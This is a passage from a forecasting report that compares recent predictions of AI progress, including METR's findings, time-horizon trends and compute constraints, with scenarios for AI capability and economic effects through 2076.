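The largest change followed METR's report on Anthropic. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They interpreted METR's findings as showing that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

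Several methods supported the new date. Extrapolating recent gains in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research that AI completes gave late 2027. Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work implied mid-2028. Among the runs of the forecasters' full model that matched METR's 1.7, the median was February 2027. Most of these methods draw on METR's report or Anthropic's data, so their agreement is much weaker confirmation than it seems.

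Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions how much more productive AI has made researchers. By his calculation, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than its best models. When OpenAI asked its staff about a similar choice, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its compute to use current models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to a speed-up of about 1.3 times. GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant, so the gain over having no AI must be larger, but probably not five times larger.

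He also objects that METR measured only the automation of AI research. An AI that outclassed every AI researcher might still lack the data to outclass lawyers or doctors. This is the weakest step in the forecast for top-expert-dominating AI, because feedback on hard-to-check work is scarce and automated researchers would not necessarily make it plentiful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, accepts more of the argument. He gives a little under a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

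The AI Futures Project's forecast of 35% to 65% by the end of 2027 is far higher than LEAP's of about 20% by 2039. Different definitions explain a small part of the gap. LEAP requires a commercial product, a limit on cost and the agreement of a majority of panellists, while the AI Futures Project requires none of these but sets a higher standard of performance. LEAP's experts also answered six months before METR's report and did not assume that development would go unhindered. The rest of the gap reflects a real disagreement about whether automated research leads quickly to AI that can do everything else.

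### Scoring the recent record

In October 2026 Todd, an AI writer and LEAP panellist, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did so by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but anyone who had read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

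| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR 80% time horizon | 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 (LEAP medians) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
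| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

FrontierMath is a set of original problems, written by mathematicians, whose answers a program can check. Todd's 32% was bolder than most forecasts, and he did not expect 97% until 2030. He attributes his low forecasts largely to two mistakes. He did not know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated every percentage point as an equal step, though a rise from 2% to 4% may represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

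The time-horizon forecast failed even sooner. The 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when wave 8 opened. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The same experts did not expect an even chance of an eight-hour horizon until 2030. If the working week reported in November is a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, the usual five-to-one ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons implies that the 80% horizon is already about eight hours.

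The largest error was in mathematics. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward, in September 2026. By October, he says, it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 had expected such a result in about 2054, so their forecast appears to have been 28 years too late, for something that happened less than two years after the survey. LEAP's experts came closer, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve such a problem by 2040. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between AI's ability to answer hard questions with known answers and its ability to have new ideas.

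Not every forecast was too low. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. His forecast that the leading AI companies would have $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

*AI 2027* has a similarly mixed record. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of predicted progress took about 18 months. With data to July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75%, and the AI Futures Project put it at 70% to 90% in August. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in February too, so some of the variation comes from the method.

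The results of individual predictions vary more than the average suggests. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation was lower than predicted. By September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with the $38 billion predicted for the scenario's leading company. AI's contribution to research speed was well behind schedule in the February grading, but in November the project judged it five months ahead.

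A score of 65% to 90% is impressive for a scenario that most readers in 2025 considered extreme. But its authors did the grading, and its most important predictions, about automated research leading to superintelligence, are for 2027.

### Why these errors say little about 2076

Forecasters were too cautious about 2026, but this does not show that they are too cautious about 2050, partly because many of the recent misses share a cause. Progress sped up in 2024, and anyone who expected the older trend to return was then wrong about mathematics, programming and time horizons at once. A dozen such errors are therefore closer to one independent error than to twelve.

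Timing also biases the score, because in 2026 we can identify long-range forecasts that were too cautious but not yet those that were too bold. If a breakthrough predicted for 2054 happens in 2026, the forecast has already failed, but if one predicted for 2035 will actually take until 2070, nobody can mark that forecast wrong until 2035 has passed.

The same forecast can be wrong in both ways. Suppose someone assumed at the start of 2025 that time horizons would double every seven months, when in fact they doubled every 3.6 months. By mid-2026 the forecast would be too low by a factor of more than five. Now suppose that horizons keep growing at the faster rate until 2030, then slow to one doubling every 20 months as chips and money run short. The forecast would remain too low until about 2037, then be too high for the rest of the period.

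Older forecasts were often too bold. Turing and Simon both expected too much, and researchers surveyed by AI Impacts later pushed back many of their dates. Of the 18 tasks included in all the early rounds, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, respondents in 2022 and 2023 put 15 later than respondents in 2016 had. Famous failures are a biased sample, and progress in language models has since shown that some of the revised dates were too late. Even so, forecasts have not shown a consistent bias towards caution that would need correcting.

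AI systems may eventually answer these questions better than people do. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but that it is still unknown how far this success extends to other kinds of question. Developers can find out what works on ordinary questions because these resolve within months, but forecasts about 2076 will not resolve in time to help improve the systems that made them.

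Forecasters' recent record is relevant to the nearer part of long forecasts. LEAP's experts put only about a 20% chance on AGI by 2039, but the same panel has underestimated how soon agents would handle longer software tasks, so the 20% should be revised upward. The 60% chance by 2065 depends more on whether AI can learn from scarce feedback, acquire new abilities on the job and keep improving when compute grows more slowly. Solving a mathematics benchmark three years earlier than forecast provides little evidence about any of these.

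## Four trajectories to 2076 compared

The four trajectories look similar until about 2029, while developers can still multiply their compute every year, and then they diverge. The table compares what AI could do under each. The entries for 2030 extend measured trends, those for 2040 are rough estimates, and those for 2076 show only the likely direction of change.

| | Steady breakthroughs | Continued trends | Slowdown | Acceleration |
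|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must hold | Capability leaps arrive at the same average rate, whatever happens to compute, money or research effort | Compute and efficiency keep multiplying by the same factors every year | Compute growth falls, and neither new ideas nor AI researchers make up for it | AI does nearly all AI research, and its gains outpace the rising difficulty of finding ideas |
| Around 2030 | One more leap, such as agents that learn a job over months | Agents finish checkable projects that take a person a year or more | Much the same as continued trends, or somewhat less if investment falls early | AI runs the research at leading companies and beats experts at most cognitive work |
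| Around 2040 | About five more leaps, perhaps including skilled physical work | AI does most cognitive work, but compute has outgrown the electricity supply | Better and cheaper agents, with people still needed for much work that is hard to check | AI far exceeds human experts, and chips, power and experiments set the pace |
| Around 2076 | About 18 more leaps, with a range of 4 to 39 | Physically impossible for compute | AGI may or may not exist, depending mainly on new methods | Hardware and algorithms are near their limits |
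| Early sign | A new method opens up a broad class of work while compute grows slowly | Training runs reach about 10^29 FLOP by 2030, and time horizons double at a constant rate | Time horizons double more slowly soon after compute growth falls | Progress speeds up again at a company whose research compute has not |
| What would rule it out | Three leaps in two years, or none in ten | Compute growth stays below twofold a year | Progress keeps its pace for several years after compute growth falls | AI does nearly all the research for two years and progress is no faster |

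### Steady breakthroughs and continued trends

The thresholds for steady breakthroughs come from the constant-rate model. At one leap every 2.8 years, the average since 2012, there is about a 4% chance of three or more leaps in two years and a 3% chance of none in ten years. Either result would be strong evidence against a constant rate if forecasters had agreed beforehand what counts as a leap. The trajectory implies that halving the world's chip production would not change the rate of leaps, which is hard to believe.

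Continued trends are more plausible in the short run but cannot last unchanged. Spending would exceed world output in the 2030s, and by about 2037 a single training run would need all the world's electricity, even with far more efficient chips. After that, ability could keep growing exponentially only if better methods made up for the missing compute, which would require either a series of breakthroughs or automated research.

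The time-horizon data can't show when the trend will end. METR has considered fitting a logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off, but the data show no slowing. When only the early part of such a curve is visible, tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of its ceiling. Growth in compute is therefore a better early warning of a slowdown than the time horizons.

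### What a compute slowdown would cost

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much slower growth in compute would delay longer time horizons. Their model has two parts. First, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. With methods unchanged, doubling training compute lengthens the horizon by about 37%. Second, efficiency improves as companies use more compute for experiments. If training and experimental compute grow together, the two parts combine into a simple rule:

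future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

Growth here means the exponential growth rate, so halving it doubles the doubling time. If horizons double every seven months and compute growth halves, horizons will then double every 14 months.

The rule holds only if each doubling of compute lengthens the horizon by the same proportion, however large the model already is. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share nearly the same methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after a correction for the balance between model size and data. The largest models showed some levelling off, and two families are too few to settle whether the proportion stays constant.

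The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the levelling off is real, the delays grow further, and a one-week horizon at 50% success would arrive seven years late instead of two.

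The model's most important assumption is that compute, not labour, limits research, which rules out acceleration through automated research. An appendix adds human researchers to the model, but not AI that does their work. In that version, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%.

Agents reached tasks of about a working week in November 2026, roughly a year ahead of the seven-month doubling trend in the study's no-slowdown case. The study's rule that horizons grow in step with compute has not held up well either. At OpenAI, the two grew at nearly the same rate until 2025, so horizons that double every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year, would imply roughly tenfold annual growth in compute. OpenAI's compute has grown only about 4.5-fold a year, based on about threefold growth in spending and an improvement of about 49% in chips. METR's new tasks may account for part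 of the difference, but reinforcement learning and AI assistance probably contributed too, and the model doesn't represent either separately.

OpenAI's spending plans have also grown. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that in February the company gave investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030, while its private July presentation for a computing deal put the figure at $856 billion. The second figure may include infrastructure that the first left out. Larger plans could postpone the slowdown if OpenAI can pay for them.

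At the recent rate, the one-month horizon would arrive in mid-2027 at 50% success and in early 2028 at 80%, before compute growth is due to slow. The delays that Whitfill and colleagues predicted for these milestones would then disappear. But Naam calculates that, at 80% success, horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measures on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Closing that gap would take a little over five doublings, or about a year and a half at the recent rate. If compute growth had already slowed and horizons doubled every 20 months, it would take more than eight years. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predicted. A slowdown around 2029 could therefore come too late to affect the benchmarks much and still delay practical automation by most of a decade.

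### What would end an acceleration

In its filing to go public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, the threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with the speedup plausibly due to automation. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, and that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. METR is more cautious about its own findings because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

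Slow experiments could be the first limit on an acceleration. A large training run takes three or four months, so a company that needs the results of one run before designing the next can complete only three or four rounds a year, however fast its AI researchers think. Smaller experiments and shorter runs would help, but some choices take a long time to prove right. Newsroom America cites this delay as the reason reinforcement learning is hard to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction. Biology and materials science would slow down sooner than AI research, because their experiments happen outside a computer.

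A shortage of chips could stop the feedback loop at about the same time, if experiments have to grow along with the leading models. Whether progress slows or accelerates therefore depends mainly on whether thought can substitute for experiments. Compute growth is due to fall around 2029, just as AI may be doing most of the research. Progress could speed up despite the shortage if AI labour can make up for scarce chips; otherwise, Whitfill and colleagues' rule becomes a much better guide.

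Energy would limit AI progress over a longer period. AI systems might design a better power station in a day, but people or robots would still have to build it and connect it to the grid. Better software alone could speed up progress a great deal on existing electricity, but an acceleration that needs ever more chips would have to wait for years of construction.

The limit on algorithmic efficiency is the hardest to estimate. Grok 4's training used about 500 times the computation of a human brain's first 32 years, so at least a 500-fold gain in efficiency may be possible, although this comparison leaves out the head start that evolution gave the brain. At today's doubling time of 4.5 months, software efficiency would rise 500-fold in a little over three years. Algorithms might become far more efficient than the brain, or differences between computer hardware and the brain might prevent them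 from matching it. Once software nears its limit, further progress will depend on how fast the supply of chips and energy grows, so an acceleration would end in a slowdown at a much higher level of ability.

### Interruptions from outside the laboratory

A temporary interruption matters less over fifty years than it seems to at the time. Suppose horizons are doubling every seven months, and a crisis stretches that to 20 months for three years. AI would miss about 3.3 doublings, which would take two years to make up once the old pace returned. An interruption would have to lower the growth rate permanently or push developers towards different methods to change the course of AI and not only delay it.

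**Loss of investment.** OpenAI will burn about $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The same outlet reports unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates, in contrast to the shortage that Epoch AI expected in May. Stan puts OpenAI's projected revenue at $350 billion in 2030, up from about $36 billion in 2026, which would require growth of 77% a year. Partners are financing much of the construction, so they would share the losses if revenue falls short.

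A Bernstein analyst estimated that OpenAI's disclosed deals imply $614 billion in spending by 2030, according to *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026), but delays and cancellations could reduce that. The analyst's estimate of annual spending peaks at $184 billion in 2031, though new contracts could raise spending in later years. If demand weakened, specialist suppliers that rely on expensive loans would suffer most. A crash would mainly delay progress, since the chips would still work and surviving companies could buy them cheaply. It would do more damage if it came just before AI could take over most research, because the feedback loop would then start later and with fewer chips.

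**War and export controls.** The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The controls slow Chinese developers and give them reason to build their own chips, so they affect which country leads more than how far AI eventually advances. A war over Taiwan would be much more disruptive, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI processors on the island. TSMC's first factory in Arizona took more than four years from announcement to volume production, and replacing most of Taiwan's output would probably take longer. Losing that output would delay the whole industry by years, but existing data centres elsewhere could keep running.

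The local votes against data centres in November 2026 slow construction and push it elsewhere. They would change AI's course only if they led to national limits, or if public opposition spread to most of the countries able to host large sites.

**Agreed limits.** The shared limits on pretraining loss that Pachocki proposed in November would probably change the direction of progress as well as its speed. Reinforcement learning can raise ability with almost no change in loss, so companies that reached the cap could turn to it and to inference compute. A limit on measured ability would cover those methods too, but it would be harder to enforce because a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests. No binding limit exists yet. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic's evidence, which would at least let legislators judge how urgent a limit is.

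### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people pay too much attention to how fast capabilities advance. They think AI changes the world when people deploy it, which will take decades even if capabilities advance quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process into four stages: new methods, such as language models; products, such as an AI code editor; early adoption, such as individuals making simple apps; and adaptation, when people and institutions reorganise around the technology.

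Each stage has its own speed limit. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, hardly anyone used reasoning models for nearly a year after their release, until GPT-5 began switching to one automatically. The slowest changes need many organisations to act together. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the downsides of the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025. They also doubt that self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence, because an AI system can't remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design.

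This view is harder to test than a forecast about capabilities. Its proponents say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it. They did predict that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. That already looks doubtful, since specialised systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on such questions, although the prediction was mainly about teams of people with good tools. The slow spread of AI through ordinary work fits the view better. At the end of 2025, people used AI for only about 6% of work tasks.

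*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the labour market will probably still be recognisable in 2035, but argues that AI could transform what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, even if its effects arrive slowly. Another objection, more important for forecasting capabilities, is that automated AI research needs only a handful of adopters, the companies that build the models. Anthropic might reorganise around its next model in thirty days even if hospitals take thirty years to reorganise around AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about the economy but wrong about how fast AI improves.

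Even slow adoption leaves time for enormous change over fifty years. If a capability first exists in 2035 and takes as long to raise productivity as electricity did in American factories, its effects would arrive between 2055 and 2075.

### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents gave the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then separately forecast the US economy under each.

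Economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate 47% and rapid 14%. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. The time horizons of late 2026 suggest that AI has already reached this, four years early, although the survey also required AI to be as cheap and reliable as people. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. These were the median forecasts of annual growth in US GDP for 2045 to 2049:

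| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even economists who assumed rapid AI progress expected economic growth no faster than the United States had after the Second World War. But they expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of that fall, or ten million lost jobs. They were very unsure about growth, with a typical range of 1% to 7%.

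Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Knowing which of the four trajectories AI is following would therefore leave much of its economic effect uncertain, because that would also depend on adoption, regulation and the jobs AI still couldn't do.

The forecasts stop at 2050, but small differences in growth would keep compounding after that. If the rates in the table held for all fifty years to 2076, the economy would be about 60% larger under rapid progress than under the overall forecast using the economists' figures, and three times as large using the AI experts'. At the low end, Karger and colleagues cite a projection by Arnon (2025) that AI will raise US GDP by 3.7% by 2075.
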